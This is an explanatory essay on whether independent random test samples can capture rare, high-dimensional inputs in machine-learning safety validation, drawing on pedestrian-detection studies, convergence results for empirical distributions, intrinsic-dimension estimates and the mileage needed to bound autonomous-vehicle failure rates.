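# Whether i.i.d. sampling can represent the tails of high-dimensional data in machine-learning safety validation

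## What an i.i.d. sample is and what safety validation needs from it

Safety validation gathers evidence that a system will be acceptably safe in the conditions where people will use it. For a machine-learning system, much of that evidence comes from tests in which engineers run the system on inputs that were not in its training data, count its errors, and infer how it will behave in use. This inference usually relies on the assumption that the test inputs are an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample of the inputs the system will receive in service. Engineers in automated driving have publicly doubted that anyone can obtain such a sample. Their standard example is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image.

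A sample is i.i.d. when every data point comes from the same probability distribution and no data point carries information about any other. In *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, Scardapane (2024) defines a dataset as pairs of inputs and correct outputs drawn i.i.d. from one unknown distribution. Photographs of cars gathered over several decades break this assumption because car models change. Scardapane treats photographs taken near a Tesla dealership, which over-represent one maker, as a failure of independence, but photographs taken there at random moments could be i.i.d. and still come from the wrong population. A claim that a sample is i.i.d. should therefore specify the distribution it was drawn from. For safety validation, the relevant one is the population distribution, the actual distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. Engineers never see it directly,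 only the sample distribution, which is the frequencies in the data they have.

The assumption licenses a substitution. A developer wants the expected risk of a model f to be low, which is its average loss over the whole population p (a loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse):

R(f) = E[ loss(y, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from p

Since p is unknown, the developer computes the average over n data points instead:

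R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Training a model by searching for the f with the lowest R̂ is called empirical risk minimisation. A low R̂ on the training data proves little. Scardapane points out that a look-up table that memorises every training pair scores perfectly but is useless on anything new. Developers therefore compute the same average on a separate test set. If the test points are i.i.d. draws from the population and were not used to develop the model, the test average is an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss over the population, with a random error that shrinks as n grows.

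### Conditions of use and how often they occur

Engineers describe the intended population through the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work: road types, weather, times of day, the presence or absence of certain traffic. An ODD for the pedestrian detector might read "city streets, up to 30 miles per hour, day and night, no snow". It contains no frequencies. The operational profile supplies them. For automated vehicles, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes it as the ODD plus probabilities over scenarios, routes, weather, traffic and driver behaviour. (A scenario is a described course of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.) The failure rate follows by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the system fails:

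failure rate = Σ P(x) · [1 if the system fails on x, otherwise 0]

The input distribution P(x) depends on where the detector is used, not on its software, so the same detector can have a higher failure rate outside a school than in a quiet suburb.

"The distribution" can mean two things here, and they are often confused. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) separates the distribution of situations as people describe them (weather, road features, traffic participants) from the distribution of raw sensor data. A camera and a laser scanner on the same car share a distribution of situations but have different distributions of sensor data. Engineers plan using descriptions such as "a child crosses from the left at dusk in light rain", but the network receives pixels, and an enormous number of different images fit that one description.

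Reliability researchers define the operational profile in two ways. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it over the whole input space and measure the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input drawn from that profile. Zhao defines it over coarser units of use and adds a second distribution for the concrete inputs within each unit. Either approach works if it preserves the variation among inputs that fit the same description. A test set could have exactly the right shares of rain, darkness and children and still be unrepresentative at the pixel level if, say, all the rain images came from one camera.

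### Exposure, severity and the equal weight of every data point

Safety engineers usually define risk as the product of exposure, meaning how often a situation arises, and severity, meaning how bad the outcome is if the system fails in it. Abrecht and colleagues compare this definition with the one in machine learning, where risk is average loss. The average accounts for exposure automatically, because frequent inputs appear often in the sample, but it accounts for severity only if someone builds it into the loss. Standard losses weight every data point equally, so missing a pedestrian 500 metres away when the car is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour adds as much to the loss as missing one directly in front of the bumper.

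In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) computed how soon the car could collide with each pedestrian in the validation set of the public nuScenes driving dataset, allowing for every movement either could make. They called a pedestrian critical if a collision was possible in less than 1.7 seconds and the distance was under 20 metres. Of some 7,700 annotated pedestrians, 159 (about 2.1 per cent) were critical. Missing all 159 would lower a detector's overall detection rate by only about two percentage points, which a developer comparing two models might easily accept in exchange for better results on distant pedestrians.

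To remedy this, they raised the training loss for each pedestrian according to criticality. The share of critical pedestrians detected rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent on one network and from 91.8 to 95.0 per cent on another, with little change elsewhere. The gains are encouraging, but with 159 cases they amount to four or five more pedestrians.

An i.i.d. sample can still estimate a severity-weighted loss without bias, because the weighted loss is also an average over the population. Leaving severity out is therefore a flaw in the loss rather than in random sampling itself. But the more severity is concentrated in rare inputs, the fewer data points determine the weighted estimate. Developers can also copy severe cases into the dataset more often than they occur, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as an adjusted exposure. The data then no longer follow the operational profile, so a plain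 average over them no longer estimates the failure rate.

### What counts as the tail

For a single quantity, such as rainfall or body height, the tail of a distribution is its far end. A street scene has dozens of attributes, and it can be rare without being extreme in any of them. Suppose five attributes of a pedestrian (clothing, posture, lighting, what hides the legs, direction of approach) each take an unusual value one time in twenty. If they were independent, all five unusual values would occur together about three times in ten million. Real attributes are correlated, so this figure is only an illustration, but most rare scenes in driving data are probably rare because they combine attributes that are each fairly ordinary.

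The tail, for inputs like these, means the kinds of input that each occur with low probability, so it depends on how inputs are sorted into kinds. If they were sorted by exact pixel values, practically every image would be unique and therefore in the tail, while sorting them only by whether a pedestrian is present would leave no tail at all. Abrecht and colleagues similarly note that "case" can mean a whole driving situation or a changed patch in an image. Two teams that sort inputs differently can disagree about whether the same dataset covers the tail.

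A tail is heavy when its probabilities fall off more slowly than exponentially. If the kinds of input are ranked from most to least common and each is half as probable as the one before, all those beyond the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million, which a tester can ignore. If the probability instead falls as the inverse square of the rank, their combined probability is about 3 per cent, though each kind is rare. Statisticians call the combined probability of the kinds absent from a given sample its missing mass. Abrecht and colleagues write that the distribution of driving conditions is long-tailed and "potentially" heavy-tailed, but they do not measure it. They are right to be cautious, because how much the tail matters for safety depends on whether it is heavy.

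Rarity is also different from danger and difficulty. How rare an input is depends on the operational profile, how dangerous it is depends on what a failure would lead to, and how difficult it is depends on the model and its sensors. In the nuScenes data, critical pedestrians were a small minority, and missing them would have been most dangerous, yet they were easier to detect than the others. With the ordinary unweighted loss, one network tested by Lyssenko and colleagues detected 88 per cent of critical pedestrians and 44 per cent of non-critical ones, and a second detected 92 and 65 per cent. This is presumably because people close to the car fill more of the image. A mostly hidden pedestrian, by contrast, is hard for any camera to detect, whether or not the situation is common. A detector can also fail on a rare input without consequence, as when a vehicle mistakes an unfamiliar sign for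 a different one but both mean "stop". A plan to "test the tail" that simply collects rare inputs will therefore spend much of its testing on inputs that are neither difficult nor dangerous.

### The claim about high-dimensional samples

Abrecht and colleagues, four engineers at the car supplier Bosch, state the doubt about i.i.d. samples most explicitly. They note that empirical risk minimisation assumes i.i.d. sampling so that the sample will approximate the population well. But when the distribution has as many dimensions as that of driving data, they write, even an approximately i.i.d. sample is "very difficult" to obtain. They add that the tails need particular attention when events in them have a non-negligible probability. They make this claim in a background passage and give no proof or numbers to support it.

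Willers, Sudholt and colleagues listed nine "safety concerns" in an earlier paper from the same company, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). They used the term for underlying properties of deep learning that can make a perception system unsafe or its safety hard to assess. The 2024 paper, which shares two of its authors with the earlier one, refines the list to fourteen. The first concern on the older list was that the development data might approximate the real world badly. Another was that testers could capture rare critical situations by chance only with a practically impossible number of driving hours. In discussing remedies, Willers and colleagues called it highly non-trivial to find suitable random samples at the level of pixels, "mainly due to the dimensionality of the data". They proposed to specify the content of the data in words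 first, check the frequencies of the specified variations, and then search the raw data for what the words had missed.

High dimensionality does little to make an i.i.d. sample harder to draw, but it can make the sample less like its population. If a fleet operator had a recording of every second of a year's driving and picked ten thousand of those seconds with a random number generator, the result would for practical purposes be an i.i.d. sample of that year, however many pixels each image had. Drawing such a sample before release is hard mainly because no such archive exists and real recordings come in long stretches from the same few streets. The Bosch engineers conflate drawing an i.i.d. sample with getting one that resembles its population when they justify i.i.d. sampling by the good approximation it is supposed to deliver.

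Statisticians encountered this ambiguity long ago. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how Anders Kiaer, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, thought of a good sample as an approximate miniature of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman doubted that anyone could define a representative sample in general, and proposed defining a representative method of sampling and estimation instead. On this view, we trust a sample because of the procedure that produced it, even if the particular draw is unlucky.

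*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) acknowledges that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) sets out the certification scheme of the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria, which follows Neyman's approach. The developer describes the domain and a sampling procedure, and test data count as representative if they were drawn independently and at random according to that description. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet an exact definition of representativeness for high-dimensional datasets.

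### Three tasks for a sample

Whether an i.i.d. sample is good enough depends on what it is used for. For safety validation, it must meet at least three requirements, and people tend to use the word "representative" for all of them.

The most modest task is to estimate one average, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector misses in ordinary use. Random draws suffice for this, and the calculation does not involve the number of pixels. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a certifier requires more than 90 per cent accuracy and a system scores 94 per cent. With 100 random test cases, the result could still be luck, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do as well about 12 per cent of the time. With 200 cases, that probability drops to about 3 per cent and the system passes. A failure rate is also an average, so random sampling can in principle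 measure rare failures, but it needs more cases as the rate falls. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one group. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a hypothetical scratch detector for metal parts, 80 per cent of them blue and the rest red. The detector could score 80 per cent on a random sample by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong.

Resembling the whole distribution is a far larger demand. The sample would have to be Kiaer's miniature, with every combination of attributes in its true proportion, so that it could be used to answer any question. Chasalow and Levy judge this impossible, because the sample would have to match the joint distribution of all variables and nobody can check them all. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet,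 a large image collection. They could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group. For the pedestrian detector, the list of attributes would be much longer. The claim about high-dimensional data is strongest when the sample must resemble the whole distribution.

Safety validation also needs the sample to include rare cases, such as wheelchair users at night and children half hidden by a bus. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this coverage and contrast it with the miniature, because coverage does not require true proportions and usually works better without them. The *MLEAP final deliverable* from EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, similarly treats a dataset's completeness and representativeness as separate properties, and names corner cases alongside them. An i.i.d. sample covers a kind of input only in proportion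 to its frequency. If one pedestrian in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample the size of the nuScenes validation set has roughly a 7 per cent chance of including at least one.

A dataset with good coverage generally gives a poor estimate of the average. Willers and colleagues warn against adding rare scenarios to the test set that measures general performance, because the set would then no longer be an i.i.d. sample. Zhao describes the same tension between debug testing, which favours hard and suspicious cases in order to find faults, and acceptance testing, which imitates real use in order to estimate how often failures will occur. An old study of nine large IBM software products shows how much the results of the two can differ. About a third of the observed faults were of a type that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing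 a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A tester who has found a hundred rare cases in which the pedestrian detector fails has useful information, but cannot yet estimate how often it will miss somebody on the road. That estimate also requires the frequency of each case in use, which a collection of rare cases does not contain.

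## How the number of dimensions affects what a sample can show

The number of dimensions does not slow the convergence of a single average. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary use, and a tester runs it on n pedestrians drawn at random. However many pixels an image has, each trial produces one number, 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and the tester averages these numbers. Because the draws are independent, the typical error of the average is

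√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true miss rate. With 10,000 pedestrians, that is about 0.2 percentage points, and four times as many pedestrians would halve it. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, point out that the same holds when the quantity being averaged is itself a long vector: for bounded data, the mean squared error falls as 1/n in any number of dimensions, even infinitely many.

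The tester can also compute many averages from one sample, such as the share of all pedestrians who are both in the rain and missed. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each average, the sample size needed to keep K averages accurate at once grows only with the logarithm of K. A million averages need about five times as much data as one. However, the inequality bounds only the absolute error. An error of 0.2 percentage points is tolerable when the miss rate is 5 per cent, but it makes the estimate useless when the miss rate is 0.001 per cent.

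### The distance between a sample and its population

Dimension does its damage when the sample has to resemble the whole distribution, as in Kiaer's miniature. Statisticians often measure the resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe as roughly the least effort it takes to rearrange one distribution into another. Imagine the population as sand spread over the space of possible inputs, and the sample as n equal piles, one at each data point. The distance is how far a grain travels on average under the cheapest plan for moving the sand into the piles:

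W₁ = minimum over all plans of E‖X − Y‖

Here X is a random input from the population and Y is the data point to which the plan sends it.

W₁ has an equivalent definition in terms of 1-Lipschitz functions, which change by at most one unit when the input moves by one unit. W₁ is at most ε exactly when the sample average of every such function is within ε of its population average. A sample with a small W₁ would therefore give accurate averages for all sufficiently smooth functions, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would not guarantee an accurate miss rate, because a miss is not a smooth function of the input and jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary between inputs.

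Such closeness is expensive. For a population inside a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, with d at least 3, Chewi and colleagues prove that the expected distance satisfies

E[W₁] ≤ C · √d · n^(−1/d)

for some constant C, and that no faster rate holds in general. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give a short explanation for the case where the population fills the cube evenly. Cut the cube into about as many equal cells as there are data points, so that each cell has side n^(−1/d). When n points fall at random on n equally likely cells, about 37 per cent of the cells stay empty, and most of the probability in an empty cell is some sizeable fraction of a cell's width away from the nearest data point. With a million points in three dimensions, the cells are a hundredth as wide as the cube. In 100 dimensions they are 87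 per cent as wide, so a million points hardly divide the space at all.

Halving an error that scales as n^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions and about 10^30 times as much in 100 dimensions. Halving the error of a single average takes only four times as much. The requirements differ because the data needed to keep many averages accurate at once grows with the logarithm of their number. That logarithm is small for a million averages, but Chewi and colleagues show that it may grow like (1/ε)^d for the smooth functions one can tell apart at resolution ε, so keeping all of their averages accurate can take far more data.

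Choosing the data more cleverly can improve coverage, but it does not get around this limit. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove essentially the same lower limit for any n points, even points placed by hand and weighted unequally. Some schemes work better than random sampling for a single known function, but Weed and Bach show that i.i.d. draws already achieve the best possible rate over all smooth functions together, for a wide class of populations. A sample's failure to be a miniature of the population is therefore a limitation of small datasets in large spaces, and it affects other ways of choosing the data as well as i.i.d. sampling.

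### Counting combinations of attributes

Engineers usually describe scenes by attributes, and the same difficulty then appears in the number of possible combinations. Twenty attributes with four levels each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road, have 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^12. A dataset of a million scenes can contain at most one in a million of them. Ten billion scenes would still miss more than 99 per cent, and adding a twenty-first attribute with four levels would quadruple the total number of combinations.

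A sample can easily cover combinations of only a few attributes. There are 190 pairs of attributes, with 16 combinations of levels each, or 3,040 in all. If all levels were equally common, a million scenes would include about 62,500 examples of each of these combinations. For any particular ten attributes, they would include about one example per combination. A dataset can therefore look complete to an engineer who checks attributes two at a time, as some coverage metrics do, while almost every combination of all the attributes is missing.

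The number of cells overstates the problem because many are impossible or nearly so, such as low sun at midnight or a dry road in heavy rain. Real driving is also concentrated in a small part of the rest. A trillion cells are too many to test one by one, but their number does not determine the missing mass, which is how often a car in service will encounter a combination that was absent from the tests.

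### New points outside the convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines what it means in high dimensions for a new input to lie "between" known ones. It uses the convex hull of a dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under the paper's definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull of the training data and extrapolates when it falls outside.

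For points spread evenly through a ball, a 1988 theorem shows that as the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the dataset's convex hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. At d = 100, this is about 10^13 points. A calculation for normally distributed data shows why this number grows exponentially. If each of 100 coordinates is an independent standard normal variable, a typical new point is about √100 = 10 units from the centre. Along the line from the centre to that point, the positions of the existing points follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of a million such values is about 5. The new point is therefore about twice as far out in its own direction as any point in the dataset, although it is a typical draw from the same distribution.

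Balestriero and colleagues then tested three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet. They kept either a patch from the middle of each image or a shrunken version of the whole, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. The share inside fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values. It became negligible long before they reached full images, and the largest patches they tried had 147 values, less than 1 per cent of the number in an ImageNet picture. They also tested the internal features that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90 per cent of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 features it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent.

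Image classifiers perform very well on test sets that lie almost wholly outside the convex hull of the training data, and Balestriero and colleagues argue against treating a point's position outside the hull as a prediction of failure. A point is outside if it exceeds the data in just one of a vast number of directions, most of which have nothing to do with whether the picture shows a pedestrian. An everyday street scene is outside for the same reason as a bizarre one, so an alarm based on the hull would go off for both. An unrealistic image can also lie inside the hull. For example, a half-transparent overlay of two training photographs is inside because it is a weighted average of them, though no working camera would produce it.

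In one of their artificial datasets, all the points lie along a single bent line, so one number is enough to specify any of them, but the line turns through every dimension of the space. New points on the line still fell outside the hull unless the dataset was exponentially large, even though a model that had learned the line would handle them easily. Whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data, whereas difficulty for a learner depends much more on how many independent ways the data can vary.

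### Intrinsic dimension

The main reply to this argument uses the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. Pixels in a real photograph are far from independent. If a street scene can vary in only about thirty ways that matter, the relevant d is about thirty, whatever the camera's resolution.

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. The estimator that Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied to popular image collections turns this into a formula. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

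d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, …, k − 1

In many dimensions the nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures of dogs from ten freely varying inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. They obtained 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures have 150,528 pixel values, depending on the number of neighbours k, and 22 to 37 for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

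They also showed that learning depends much more on the intrinsic dimension than on the number of pixels. Networks needed more training images to reach a given accuracy as the intrinsic dimension of generated pictures rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, made almost no difference. If these results carry over to driving, the number of pixels is the wrong measure of the sampling problem that Willers and colleagues described, and a higher-resolution camera does not by itself make a sample less adequate.

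Even when data has low intrinsic dimension, collecting a sample that closely matches the whole distribution can be impractical. At the general convergence rate, halving the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as much data in 26 dimensions, and about 9 trillion times as much in 43.

Recent work also makes the estimates look much less certain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the handwritten digit 1 and obtained values from 8 to 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways (two for the camera position, one for the lighting), the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, obtained values from 21 to 72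 for ImageNet's koala pictures, depending on the method and on whether they first evened out the contrast. When they built artificial data with 70 true dimensions and let the overall strength of the signal vary from point to point, much as contrast varies between photographs, a leading method returned about 23. Methods based on distances tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because even the nearest neighbours are then far away. Newer estimates that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, are far higher. Huang and colleagues cite values of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits, where the neighbour-distance method gave 13 or 14 for the whole collection.

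There seems to be no comparable measurement for driving scenes. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) represents traffic scenes by 32 learned variables, but the researchers chose that number as a model setting, so it does not measure how many ways traffic can vary. An estimate from a fleet's video would presumably be too low, because consecutive frames of a drive are correlated. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a dataset of video sequences recorded at several light levels, reports a lower intrinsic dimension than standard image collections have and attributes this to the strong correlation between frames over time.

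### Whether simple structure helps with the tail

Weed and Bach showed that a sample can converge quickly to its population even when the population is only approximately simple, up to a certain sample size. They scale distances so that no two inputs are more than 1 apart. If the population consists of m tight clusters of radius Δ, the expected Wasserstein distance between sample and population is at most 12·√(m/n) as long as n is below m/(2Δ)². This bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), like the error of an ordinary average, and with 1,000 clusters of radius 0.01 it holds up to 2.5 million data points. Beyond that size, the detail inside the clusters begins to matter and the true dimension can slow convergence. A population that stays within 0.01 of a suitably regular ten-dimensional surface likewise behaves as if it had ten dimensions until n reaches about 10^15, which is larger than any driving dataset,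 even if it really has thousands of dimensions. In practice, then, approximate simplicity is as good as exact simplicity, and the rate n^(−1/d), with d equal to the number of pixels, is much too pessimistic for real data.

This gain applies to the bulk of the distribution. Weed and Bach define dimension in a way that allows ignoring a small share of the probability. Their results for more realistic cases, such as clusters with blurred edges, require only that most of the population lie near the simple structure. The rest hardly affects the distance. If all the rare and dangerous scenes together have a probability of one in 10,000, leaving them out of the population would change W₁ by at most 0.0001. A sample could therefore converge at the fast rate and be extremely close to its population in W₁ without containing any of these scenes.

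Estimates of intrinsic dimension have the same bias towards what is common, since they average over the sampled points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced another widely used estimator, shows that the estimate rises as the number of points grows and noisier directions of variation begin to register. The estimates will mostly miss directions in which the data rarely vary. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) summarises evidence that each class of image has its own low intrinsic dimension, so a collection of images is more like many thin sheets than like one. Low dimension helps a sample to fill in the sheets on which it already has points, but whether it has any points on the sheet for overturned lorries, for example, depends on how probable such images are.

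Fournier and Guillin's main theorem separates the two difficulties in a single formula. For d of at least 3, and leaving aside one borderline case, the expected distance is at most a constant times

n^(−1/d) + n^(−(q−1)/q)

The first term captures the effect of dimension, and the second captures the effect of the tail. The second term's exponent depends on q but not on d. Here q is greater than 1 and the average of ‖X‖^q must be finite, so a heavier tail allows only a smaller q. With q = 1.25 in three dimensions, halving the first term takes 8 times as much data and halving the second takes 32 times as much, so reducing the number of dimensions further would help very little.

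They also show that the second term is real. For a population with a power-law tail, there is always a region just beyond the reach of the sample whose probability is proportional to 1/n, and the chance that all n draws miss it does not shrink as n grows. Their tail consists of inputs far from the centre, and a rare street scene need not be extreme in any attribute. But the chance of missing a region depends only on its probability, so that part of the argument also applies to rare scenes. A million random draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing a kind of event that occurs once in a million draws, whether it takes one number to describe the event or a hundred thousand. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise lists a "curse of dimensionality" and a "curse of sparsity" as separate obstacles; the second is that failures are rare and therefore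 slow to find.

Every additional attribute gives a scene another way to be unusual. Suppose each of the twenty attributes has one usual level, with a probability of 85 per cent, and three unusual levels at 5 per cent each, and that all the attributes vary independently. About 65 per cent of scenes then have at most three unusual attributes, and those scenes occupy only 32,551 of the trillion possible combinations. A random sample of a million scenes would contain nearly all of these combinations, so it would cover most driving. But 17 per cent of scenes have five or more unusual attributes, and a new scene of this kind would have less than a 3 per cent chance of matching any scene in the sample. Correlations between real attributes would change these figures, probably improving coverage, and not every unmatched scene is difficult.

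## How much random testing it takes to bound a rare failure rate

A failure rate is a single average, so what makes it expensive to measure is rarity, not dimension. To find the minimum cost, suppose that the sampling is perfect: every test mile is an independent draw from the operational profile, and nobody changes the software during the test. (Real test miles are correlated, which raises the cost.)

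Let p be the probability of failure per mile. The probability that a car drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" usually means a probability of 5 per cent or less. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the number of failure-free miles needed is

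n ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car's failure rate is below one per million miles takes 3 million failure-free miles. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a car with a failure rate at or above that limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be below it before the test.

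In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this bound to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, testers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would need only about 4 million miles without one.

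A car can easily fail this test without being dangerous. One exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. The chance would still be 78 per cent for a car twice as safe, and 26 per cent for one ten times as safe. The test is practical only for a car that is much safer than the limit it has to meet. If one death occurs, reaching the same confidence takes 4.7/p miles (about 435 million) instead of 3/p.

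### Measuring the rate instead of bounding it

A developer who wants to know the failure rate, and not just that it is below some limit, has to wait for failures. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by n. Dividing its typical error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by p gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. Getting the typical error down to 10 per cent of p requires 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ samples, compared with 3 million for the zero-failure bound. A 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 10 per cent requires almost four times as many samples as that typical error does.

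Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet of 100 cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, and that safety becomes harder to measure as cars improve.

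The car industry uses the same arithmetic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, turns an acceptable level of risk into a driving distance. Its example is an automatic emergency braking system that might activate for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers divide the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, add a safety factor, and treat the result as the minimum average distance between false activations. A statistical model like the one above then gives the required test distance.

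For highly automated cars, this procedure gives test distances too long to drive, and Betschinske and colleagues found no general agreement on how much testing is enough. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars whose drivers may stop watching the road need about as much test driving as current systems whose drivers must keep watching. This bases the amount on precedent, even though failures matter more when the driver isn't watching. The researchers also reviewed proposals for reducing the distance, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

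### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything a developer knows about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. An assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to obtain a posterior. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and with few or no failures in the data, details chosen for mathematical convenience can determine the answer.

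Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. In the main example, these beliefs are:

- With a probability θ of 90 per cent, the car meets an engineering goal ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, which is a hundred times better than human drivers.
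- The rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The assessor then finds the one that gives the least posterior confidence in the claim they want to make, here that the car is at least as safe as a human driver (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has only two possible failure rates. If no deaths have occurred, it gives a probability of 90 per cent to ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and 10 per cent to a rate just above p. A car with that second rate barely violates the claim, so it is the hardest unacceptable car to detect.

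Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n miles without a death:

confidence = θ·e^(−nε) / [ θ·e^(−nε) + (1 − θ)·e^(−np) ]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) had given the same figure a year earlier.

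The saving comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who starts at 90 per cent gives odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. If θ is 50 per cent, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. If θ is 10 per cent, it gives 476 million. If θ is 95 per cent, the assessor needs no test driving. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief that the car is better than its goal.

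Much therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, records of how similar systems performed, and verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car when its main software fails. Engineers can check a simple emergency stop by conventional methods if it does not rely on machine learning, but it helps only when something detects the problem and stopping is safe. Few comparable cars have long enough records to show how often such confidence has been justified. The 90 per cent is an illustration, and no developer has shown that it applies to a real car.

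#### After a fatality

The comparison reverses once a death occurs in testing. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support the stricter claim that the car is at least 20 per cent safer than human drivers. They describe this as 10 to 20 times more than other methods need. The lowest competing figure, 5 billion miles, comes from Kalra and Paddock's test, which shows only that a car is better than human drivers, not that it is 20 per cent better. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely supports the 20 per cent claim after 6.4 billion miles, so about 12 times is the fairer comparison.

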